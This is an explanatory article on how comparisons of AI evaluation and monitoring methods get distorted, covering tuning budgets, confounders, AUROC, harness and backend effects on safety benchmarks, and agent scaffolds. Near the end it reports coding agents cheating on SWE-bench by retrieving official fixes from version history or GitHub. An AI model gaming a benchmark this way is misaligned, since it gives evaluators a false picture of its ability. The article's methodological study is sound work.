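# Fair Comparison of AI Evaluation and Monitoring Methods

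## What is compared, and what can distort the result

Researchers regularly publish new methods for measuring language models and other AI systems, which they say work better than the old ones. Evaluation methods score a system on a capability or a behaviour. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In red-teaming, testers attack a system with inputs meant to make it misbehave and count how often they succeed. When no simple rule can mark an answer, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to grade it.

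A monitor is a classifier that checks a running system and flags a target behaviour, such as lying, in a particular exchange. It may read the system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. A language-model monitor is a second model that reads the text and returns a suspicion score. A hallucination detector flags statements that a model has made up.

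A paper that proposes a new method compares it with a baseline, an existing method that the new one must outperform for the paper's claim to hold. Standards for such comparisons are still being developed. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was collecting public comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

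### What "A beats B" claims

"Method A beats method B" is a causal claim. It means that replacing B with A, and changing nothing else, improves the result. *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (Wankmüller, 2022) explains what it would take to show this. The comparison needs two versions of one processing system, meaning the whole chain of steps from preparing the data to training the final model. The versions are identical except that one uses A and the other uses B. The difference in their expected performance is the effect of the method on that system. Researchers usually want to know the average effect over all the systems that might use A or B, since a swap that helps one system may do nothing for another.

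Wankmüller finds that published comparisons tend to have two flaws. Some compare systems that differ in several methods at once, so nobody can tell which difference produced the gain. Others replace one method with another in only one or two systems, then draw conclusions about the method in general.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the same idea as a formula for changes to the way developers train a model. For a training recipe ψ and a change a, the effect on an outcome y is

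τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) the outcome without it, and E the average over random variation. An estimate of τ can go wrong because the sample is too small, because something other than the change produced the difference, because the effect does not carry over to the setting that matters, or because the score does not capture the construct, the property it is meant to measure. The second failure often comes from a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice of method and the outcome. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example. Newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, and it is tempting to credit their architecture. Over the same years, though, developers increasingly tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks.

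### Scores, thresholds and data splits

Most monitors give each item a score, and the user picks a threshold and flags everything at or above it. Items that show the target behaviour are called positives, and the rest are negatives. The detection rate is the share of positives that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The threshold in use is the operating point, which researchers usually state as a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

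AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. AUROC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It is easy to compute by hand. Suppose a monitor scores three positives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and three negatives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs of one positive and one negative.

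| | Negative 0.6 | Negative 0.5 | Negative 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |
| Positive 0.8 | higher | higher | higher |
| Positive 0.3 | lower | lower | higher |

The positive wins seven pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

A second monitor scores the positives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the negatives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Its AUROC is also 7/9. If the user tolerates no false alarms, the first monitor catches two positives and the second catches one. To catch all three positives, the user must accept two false alarms from the first monitor but one from the second. Which monitor is better depends on the operating point, so AUROC alone is not enough to choose between them.

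Researchers usually divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets, as Wankmüller describes. They train several models per method on the training set, compare them on the validation set, then run only the best model for each method on the test set and report its score. The models differ in configuration, the full set of choices under which a method runs, such as its prompt or learning rate. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the computation spent on trying them. The best validation score among many configurations is partly luck, so the final score should come from data that played no part in the choice. Chance also affects each run through random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

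### Five sources of a false difference

In an invented example, a bank's chatbot sometimes quotes fees that do not exist. A team compares two monitors for catching these replies: a probe on the chatbot's activations and a language model that reads the text. The probe scores higher, but this could happen in at least five ways even if the probe is not the better method.

The first is implementation and software. If the program that feeds the language-model monitor cuts every reply off after 300 words, and the chatbot tends to mention fees at the end, the monitor never sees them. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on machine-learning evaluation, describes real cases of this sort. Settings that papers often leave out can change BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second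 place on one translation leaderboard was 0.14. The review also describes two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and its predecessor TRPO. PPO's code included several refinements that improved results more than the change of algorithm did. PPO still won when both algorithms had the refinements or neither had them, so the ranking was correct, but most of the gain had been attributed to the wrong cause. Errors can also arise outside the researchers' own harness, the software that prompts a model, collects its answers and scores them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that some companies hosting open models returned errors or truncated answers, which lowered the models' scores.

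The second source of distortion is unequal tuning effort. If a team tries forty configurations of the probe but writes only one prompt for the language-model monitor, it compares the best of forty attempts with a first draft. This can happen without bad faith. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that researchers control their own baselines and can easily pick a setting that suits the new technique without knowing whether it suits the old one. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found this effect in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the leaderboard. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned only the learning rate of a baseline that many papers had used to compare optimisers,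 the algorithms that update a model's weights in training. This made training up to twice as fast, which is as large as the gain claimed for many of the new optimisers.

The way data is collected can also give one method an unfair lead. Suppose the team took its false-fee replies from March and its honest replies from June, and the bank changed the chatbot's greeting in between. The probe can now separate the two sets by the greeting. The language-model monitor does not have this advantage because it was not trained on these examples. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between two sets of data, in this case the positives and the negatives. Liao and colleagues report a medical example in which X-ray classifiers for collapsed lungs had learned to detect chest drains, a treatment that most of the positive patients had already received. When researchers filtered out those images,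 performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets. A blind baseline, which lacks the information that the tested method is supposed to use, can expose such shortcuts. If a classifier that sees only the first line of each reply does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects false fees. The choice of tasks can also affect the comparison, even when each task is sound. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that selecting different benchmark tasks can significantly change the relative performance of algorithms.

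Scoring and labels are a fourth source of distortion. Suppose an LLM judge labelled the bank's replies and recognised an invented fee only where the word "fee" appeared, so that an invented "service charge" counted as honest. The language-model monitor would correctly flag these replies, but each flag would count as a false alarm. The probe, trained on the same labels, would have learned to let them pass. A judge's verdicts can also change with the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded a judge's instructions in five ways without changing their meaning and had it rank four models. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and one model placed anywhere from first to last. The judge's agreement with humans seemed largely unaffected, so a check against human labels might not have revealed the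 problem.

Finally, chance can distort the result. If the test set contains 40 false-fee replies, and the probe catches 31 and the other monitor 28, the probe leads by only three replies, and another random seed might reverse that. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with different prompts and different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread of about twelve questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Significance tests are meant to catch this, but Wankmüller notes that the common version, which resamples the test questions, does not account for chance differences in which examples a method was trained on.

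### Three questions about which method is better

Even a team that avoids all five problems has to decide which question to answer. It could test which monitor works best as people would use it, which underlying idea is better with all else equal, or which monitor performs best with the same resources. These questions need different experiments, and the best monitor may differ between them.

Medicine has long separated the first two. *Making trials matter* traces the distinction to the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch, who contrasted "pragmatic" trials, which inform a choice between treatments, with "explanatory" trials, which test a precise causal hypothesis. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells their example, in which patients take a drug for 30 days before radiotherapy to make their tumours more sensitive to it. In the explanatory trial, the control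 group also waits 30 days, so that only the drug differs. In the pragmatic trial, the control group gets radiotherapy at once, as it would in a hospital. If the delay does more harm than the drug does good, patients who take the drug could do better than the control group in the explanatory trial but worse in the pragmatic one.

For the bank, an all-else-equal design would give both monitors the same information and the same labelled examples, and test them on the same replies. An as-used design would give each monitor the data, software and prompt its makers recommend. If the probe wins here because its makers supply better training data, the bank has a good reason to buy it, but a researcher learns little about whether activations carry more information than text. A similar choice arises for agents. An agent is a model that acts through a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, memory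 and a loop. Evaluators disagree about whether to standardise the scaffold or to put work into elicitation, which means bringing out each model's best performance.

Cost can also change which monitor catches more. Suppose the language-model monitor catches 90% of the false-fee replies it checks and the probe catches 60%, at the same false-alarm rate, but the language-model monitor costs a hundred times as much per reply. On a budget that covers running the probe on every reply, the language-model monitor can check only one reply in a hundred. If those replies are chosen at random, it catches 0.9% of all false-fee replies, while the probe catches 60%.

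A comparison of optimisers can mislead if it leaves out some of the computation they use. Wen and colleagues compared optimisers by how many tokens, the word fragments a model trains on, each needed to reach the same quality. By this measure, the best new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned baseline on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The measure omits the extra computation that some of these optimisers need at each step. Good engineering can keep that extra computation below 10%, which is small beside a 1.4-fold gain but could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain.

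### When identical settings are unfair

A comparison can be unfair even when every setting is held fixed, because a setting may suit one method and not the other. There is good evidence that this happens often.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed to adapt a language model. It trains a pair of small matrices in selected layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Researchers have proposed many variants intended to improve on it, including PiSSA, which starts the small matrices from the main components of the original weights. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with both methods, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The table gives some of their results as percentages of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

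| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 for both | 15.7 | 19.5 |
| 0.0011 for both | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Each at its own best | 20.5 | 20.7 |

The first two rows are both controlled comparisons with identical settings, but a different method wins in each, by about four points. In the last row the gap is 0.2 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.8 for either method. Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting point of training. The best learning rate tends to be lower where the loss surface is more sharply curved. On another small model, they found that PiSSA started where the curvature was about ten times higher than for LoRA, and that its best learning rate was ten times lower.

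Of the 64 LoRA papers Lee and colleagues surveyed, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that many variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates, but the best led by only 0.08 points at higher rates. Some leads may survive tuning. Lee and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and they mention a variant outside their study that reportedly kept an advantage of about 2% under a broad search.

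Prompts can distort a comparison in a similar way. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a prompt optimised for one model is suboptimal for another, and that the best templates fail to transfer even within a model family. When *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) scored six models under the best-performing prompt instead of a standard one, average accuracy rose by 6% and the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends prompt optimisation as a standard step when choosing a model for an application, but its experiments did not repeat the optimisation, so they cannot show how much of the change in ranking was due to chance.

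Researchers usually address this by giving each method a comparable search budget and choosing its configuration on validation data, instead of using the same setting for all of them. A shared default is still the right test for people who will use the method without tuning it. Separate tuning also has a risk, because, as Epoch AI warns, customising the harness for each model tempts evaluators to keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises, even if the model would do no better elsewhere.

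## The same safety benchmarks under different software and settings

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) treats the benchmark and the software that runs it, called the harness, as separate engineering problems, since a sound benchmark can run on a faulty harness. Benchmark papers often leave harness choices unspecified, so two teams can follow the same paper and run different tests. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often such choices change which of two models scores better on safety-related tests.

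### Three models, five benchmarks, 612 cells

Li and colleagues ran three open chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Every configuration used the same 292 to 295 items on each benchmark, so the choice of questions cannot explain differences between configurations.

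They varied four settings. The prompt template was a bare question, a question with a role ("You are a careful and honest assistant"), a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to reason step by step. Decoding, the rule for picking the next token, was either greedy, which always takes the most probable token, or random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7. Higher temperatures add more randomness. The prompt included zero, three or five worked examples. Answers were scored in one of two ways. In free-form scoring, the model writes a reply and the harness searches it for a label. In log-probability scoring, the harness computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and picks the highest, without generating a reply.

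Free-form scoring can be combined with every template, decoding rule and number of examples, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12. Each benchmark therefore has 48 configurations, except CrowS-Pairs, which has only the 12 that use log-probability scoring. Across three models, this gives 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration, which Li and colleagues call cells.

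Individual scores varied widely with the settings. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, and changing only the scoring method moved it by up to 46.8 points.

### How often the winner changes

A change in scores matters less if all the models move together. Li and colleagues therefore calculate a rank-flip rate for each pair of models. For models A and B and a set C of configurations, let N+ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N− the number in which B scores higher, and |C| the total, including ties. Then

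rank-flip rate = min(N+, N−) / |C|.

Suppose A leads in 30 of 48 configurations, B leads in 15, and they tie in 3. The rate, which is the share of configurations that contradict the majority result, is 15/48, or about 0.31. It cannot exceed 0.5, and any value above zero means that A and B each lead in at least one configuration. Two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would find opposite winners with probability 2 × 30 × 15 / (48 × 47), or about 0.40, which is higher than the rate.

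The table shows the rate for the least stable pair of models on each benchmark, first over all configurations and then for each scoring method separately. The last column shows how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Free-form only | Log-probability only | Orderings reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 5 |
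| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | n/a | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce all six possible rankings of the three models by changing the configuration. One of the six requires sampling at temperature 0.7, which Li and colleagues treat as a stress test because none of these benchmarks has it as a fixed default. The count also breaks ties alphabetically, so a tie can count as a new ranking. When Li and colleagues restricted CrowS-Pairs to the better-documented settings, they counted two rankings even though no pair of models strictly changed places.

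On TruthfulQA, much of the instability comes from the scoring method. The three models kept the same order in all 12 configurations with log-probability scoring. The instability rate was 0.361 with free-form scoring and rose to 0.479 when the two were combined. The scoring method does not explain the instability on ToxiGen and XSTest in the same way, because free-form scoring alone gave a rate at least as high as the combined one.

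### What the rank-flip rate leaves out

The rate gives a one-question lead the same weight as a twenty-point lead. On ToxiGen, the three models had similar average scores (75.7%, 79.8% and 81.1%), and the choice of model accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in free-form scores. With 295 items, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so some of the reversals could be sampling noise.

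Noise is a less convincing explanation for the TruthfulQA results. Yi came first and Qwen last with the bare template, greedy decoding, no worked examples and free-form scoring, and neighbouring models were at least 15 points apart. When the harness scored log-probabilities instead, Yi came last. Li and colleagues found both orders again in three random subsamples, each with 80% of the items. This is weak evidence that the orders would hold on new questions, because the subsamples overlap heavily and come from the same 295 items.

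The rate is also weak evidence of common practice. Li and colleagues assembled the grid by hand from documented defaults and related research, and they do not claim that it represents what evaluators usually do. Every configuration has equal weight, so free-form scoring contributes three-quarters of the total on most benchmarks only because it works with more decoding rules. If nearly every laboratory used greedy decoding, reversals at temperature 0.7 would rarely affect a published result. The finding is mainly a warning about what evaluators could do, deliberately or through carelessness.

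Li and colleagues had compressed the small models to four-bit weights so that they would fit on consumer hardware. Running a subset of 54 cells with 16-bit weights changed the median score by only 1.7 points, although one score changed by 20.7 points. The order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Model size may matter more. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of Qwen (32 billion parameters) and Yi (34 billion) in four configurations. On XSTest, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8, and Yi's shrank from 13.9 to 2.0. ToxiGen showed a similar pattern. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for both models, with Qwen's rising from 49.4 points to 63.1. The XSTest gap may therefore be partly a weakness of small models, while the TruthfulQA gap seems less likely to disappear with size. We can't infer from these results how the biggest commercial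 models would behave.

A harness can also contain bugs. An audit of Li and colleagues' own code found eight. The most damaging one cut off the end of long prompts, so a prompt with several worked examples could lose the question the model was supposed to answer. After the fixes, individual scores changed by up to 51 points.

### One model in three evaluation packages

Li and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three widely used packages: EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. In each, they requested 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, no worked examples, 300 items and the same seed. The scores, in percent, differed widely.

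| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Span in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 |

It would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to software, because the packages do not perform the same measurement. By Li and colleagues' account, they differ at several steps on TruthfulQA:

1. Each package draws its own 300 items. The same seed does not guarantee the same questions, because each package has its own sampler.
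2. Each then formats the prompt differently. Inspect prints the options with letters, while the other two use the text of the answers without letters.
3. The packages score different objects. Lm-evaluation-harness computes the probability of each reference answer, HELM joins the text together and ranks the resulting candidates, and Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters.
4. Inspect then needs a separate key to translate the chosen letter into a right or wrong answer.

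The third step can change the result even when the model and question are identical. A language model assigns a probability to each token in an answer, and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, and a wrong answer has three tokens, each with probability 0.2. The correct answer scores 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9 and the wrong one scores 3 × ln 0.2 = −4.8, so the wrong answer ranks higher. If the harness divides by the number of tokens, the scores become −0.7 and −1.6, and the correct answer ranks higher. A harness that compares only the letters A and B avoids this length effect, but the model must then also connect each letter to its answer.

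In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording matters by training English and Spanish models on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish model. If translation preserved the content, the two models should have learned the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the one-billion-parameter English model led by 5.3 points when the researchers scored the log-probability of each answer. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens increased the lead to 8.0 points. When the models had to write the answers, the Spanish model led by 0.1 points.

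The written test was much harder because only exact matches counted. Both models scored about 33%, and the difficulty may have hidden a real difference between them. But the log-probability test was clearly sensitive to phrasing. Replacing only the correct answers with their most favourable paraphrases raised accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest English model and 14 for the larger ones. Doing the same for only the wrong answers lowered it by 12 to 13 points. Janeiro and colleagues propose giving every option several paraphrases and using the most probable version of each, which reduced the gaps between matched models to below one point.

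The 21.7-point spread in TruthfulQA scores reflects differences in items, prompts and scoring. Li and colleagues could not measure how much each contributed without rewriting the tasks inside the packages. They also tested only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether the packages would rank models differently. If one package lowered every model's score by twenty points, the ranking would stay the same.

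There is some evidence that rankings are more stable than scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own pipeline with HELM's published results. Across six benchmarks, the median root-mean-square difference in scores was 0.071, but the two pipelines often ranked the models in the same order. However, a gap between two models in one pipeline could be absent in the other. On the MATH benchmark, HELM gave Llama-2-70B a score of 0.261 and the much smaller Llama-2-7B a score of 0.107, while the paper's pipeline gave both 0.100.

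Different implementations sometimes produce only small gaps. Four libraries that Epoch AI examined use different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Yet Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores on the benchmark were close to its independent results. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its claimed score was 65%, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspected that different evaluation settings caused the gap.

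### The program that runs the model

Every harness relies on an inference backend, the program that loads a model's weights and generates its text. Even with greedy decoding, two backends may produce different answers from the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and backends arrange their calculations differently to save time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer can change too.

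In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three models, five backends, six benchmarks and four generation modes. The models had about one billion parameters each, and the benchmarks covered factual knowledge and social bias. The first mode used greedy decoding with the same settings on every backend, and the second used sampling with matched settings. The third fixed only the maximum answer length and left the other settings at each backend's defaults, and the fourth used the defaults for everything.

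The table shows the average change in score under greedy decoding, in points on a 100-point scale, relative to calling the Hugging Face Transformers library directly.

| Model | Hugging Face pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

These are averages of absolute changes over 14 metrics, so they do not show which backend is better. LangChain used the same underlying engine as the reference, and Masoudian and colleagues attribute its effect on Llama to how it prepared the prompts. They attribute vLLM's effect on Qwen to differences in the numerical calculations. Ollama used both its own software and a converted copy of the weights, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

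Backends differed more when run with their default settings. The variance between them, averaged over models and benchmarks, was 0.00190 with all defaults and 0.00074 with greedy decoding, or about 39% of the default figure. Masoudian and colleagues caution that this percentage does not exactly separate the effect of the backends from that of the settings, because the two can interact. Some defaults were badly mismatched, such as the output limit, which was 16 tokens in vLLM and 20 in the Hugging Face backends, while Ollama had none.

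An unchanged average can hide many changed answers, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Masoudian and colleagues classified a difference as severe if more than 5% of answers switched between right and wrong. For Llama, 14 of the 16 combinations of backend and mode showed severe differences on each of four benchmarks. For Gemma, no more than four combinations did on any benchmark. These switches matter to anyone studying which questions a model fails, even if its total score barely changes. The experiment did not test whether a backend changes the ranking of models.

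*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five backends with the Transformers library on four benchmarks, using models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. All runs used greedy decoding, one question at a time and identical hardware. The largest spread for a single model was 16.6 points, but the models ranked in the same order as with Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of backend and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3 4B led a small DeepSeek model by 71 correct answers to 66 with Transformers, but trailed it by 70 to 71 with LMDeploy. With 198 questions, neither result is good evidence that one model is better.

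For models far apart in ability, then, changing the backend for all of them usually changes the scores but not the conclusion. The backend matters more when a model has to meet a fixed safety threshold. The same DeepSeek model's susceptibility to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, varied by 8.9 points between backends, which could change whether it passes.

### Running both models in one harness

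Comparing two models' scores from different backends is much riskier than changing the backend for both models. Pape and colleagues' percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show why.

| Backend | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 84.2 | 78.5 |
| LMDeploy | 84.5 | 73.5 |
| Ollama | 74.3 | 61.9 |

Llama leads in every row, by 5.8 to 12.4 points. But if one team published Llama's score measured with Ollama and another published DeepSeek's measured with Transformers, DeepSeek would appear to lead by 4.2 points. This can happen whenever a paper copies a rival's score from an earlier publication.

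The simplest remedy is to run both models in the same harness, on the same items and backend. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) does this for cybersecurity benchmarks. Its harness standardises nine settings where the benchmarks allow it, without changing the questions or reference answers. It also records the raw outputs, the extracted answers and the rate of invalid responses, so readers can tell a wrong answer from one that the software failed to read. That distinction mattered in *SafetyRepro*, where the harness extracted an answer from only 88% of replies, on average, to the step-by-step template on ToxiGen.

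A comparison can be unfair even when all models run in the same harness. In *dQwen3.5* (2026), Xue, Rout and colleagues evaluated their text-diffusion models, which can fill in words out of order, and several rivals under one decoding scheme instead of each model's released recipe. This makes the test conditions more alike, but a rival designed around its own recipe could lose performance, much as PiSSA did at LoRA's learning rate. Testing each model again with its recommended settings would show whether the dQwen3.5 models' lead depends on the common scheme.

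Evaluators can then run both models in each of several defensible configurations. They should choose these before seeing the results, as Li and colleagues did with their grid, and exclude settings that nobody would use in practice. For each configuration, they can report the difference between the models and its uncertainty, then count how often each model leads. A lead of 3 to 9 points in twelve out of twelve configurations supports a much stronger claim than a lead of less than a point in seven out of twelve, although the twelve results are not independent because they come from the same questions.

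If the winner depends on the scoring method, averaging the results would hide the disagreement, so the evaluator has to decide which method fits the intended use. For a chatbot, free-form answers are closer to what users will see, if the harness can parse them correctly. Log-probabilities may be more useful for a small model in training that cannot yet follow the answer format. Disclosure templates can record these choices, but evaluators can still select a favourable set of configurations. Tests of agents need the same precautions, and the scaffold is another setting to control.

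## Agent benchmarks: separating the model from its scaffold and machine

An agent benchmark consists of tasks that take many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. The score depends on the model, its scaffold and the machine they run on, but published scores often list only the model's name.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this practice credits models with gains that come from scaffolds. (The paper uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, as many papers on agents do.) It claims that on long tasks, when models are similar in ability, the choice of scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model.

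### How a scaffold affects the score

Let s_t be the full record of an attempt at step t, including the task, the model's earlier actions and their results. The scaffold builds a text, c(s_t), from this record, and the model chooses its next action from that text alone. The scaffold then runs the action, adds the result to the record and builds the next text. Zhang and colleagues built three scaffolds, H1 (minimal), H2 (improved) and H3 (full), that differ at several points in this loop.

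First, the scaffold determines how much of the earlier work the model sees. H1 included every earlier step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens. H2 and H3 limited the history to 32,000 tokens, summarised older steps and used keyword search to retrieve the five most relevant ones. Some H1 attempts reached a plausible fix but failed because the relevant information got lost in the long history.

Tools also affect performance. H1 offered every tool with a long description, while the other two offered only the relevant ones and returned errors in a structured form. Offering fewer tools can help, and Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

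H1 never retried a failed tool call, but H2 and H3 tried each call up to three times. For illustration, suppose each call has a 2% chance of a temporary failure, and one unhandled failure makes the agent fail the task. Over 50 calls without retries, the chance that at least one call fails is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With the same model and three independent tries per call, the chance that at least one call fails all three tries is about 0.04%.

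Finally, the scaffold determines when a run stops. All three scaffolds allowed 50 steps, so a model that would have succeeded at step 60 scored the same as one that would never have succeeded. H1 accepted empty submissions, which H2 and H3 rejected. H3 checked the work at each step and could return to an earlier state when it detected a problem.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in all three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over two runs.

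| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, then built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They do not claim that the ratio is universal, and it would shrink with more varied models and more similar scaffolds.

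They also count six reversals in nine comparisons, each pairing two models with two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. In the first of the two runs, those leads were ties, leaving only three strict reversals.

### Tracing the 45.9% and the 55.4%

The paper's best-known example uses SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. This 9.5-point gap looks about twice as large as the spread among the six leading models in Scale's scaffold, which was 4.9 points.

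The lower figure comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which gives 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60 points. The source of the higher figure is much less clear. Zhang and colleagues cite Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026) lists the score as self-reported.

Other published results for the same model make 55.4% look high. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports 49.75% for Claude Code. He works for Augment Code, which sells a competing agent, and he credits that agent with 17 more solved tasks than Claude Code, but his percentages imply 15. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports 51.4% using Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. That is close to the 51.6% that Anthropic had announced. Morph's *Augment Code vs Claude Code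 in 2026* gives a much lower figure for Claude Code, about 34.8%.

| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9 | Scale Labs |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4 | CAIS |
| Claude Code | 34.8 | Morph |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | Self-reported, listed by Quesma |

The three results for Claude Code differ by more than 20 points, so they cannot all come from the same test. With Joobandi's figure, the gap between Claude Code and SWE-Agent is 3.9 points, smaller than the gap between the six models. The scaffold probably does affect Opus 4.5's score, but the claim that it matters twice as much as the model depends on a number that nobody has independently confirmed.

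Entries on Scale's own leaderboard differ in scaffold and turn limit. The top five used a different scaffold from the others, mini-swe-agent. Some of the others had a limit of 50 turns, and the rest had 250.

Another of the paper's examples does little to support its claim that scaffolds suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues report that adding Morph's search tool, WarpGrep, reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. The gains come from Morph's internal tests, where the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model. Such similar gains could reverse the models' order only if the two were almost tied or only one of them had the tool.

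A scaffold can also raise a score by making it easier to cheat. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted command-line access could look up the official fix in a project's version history or download it from GitHub, so CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub. Morph relays a user's report that Opus 4.6 exploited the version history in 21 of 100 tasks when run in mini-swe-agent.

### How large scaffold effects usually are

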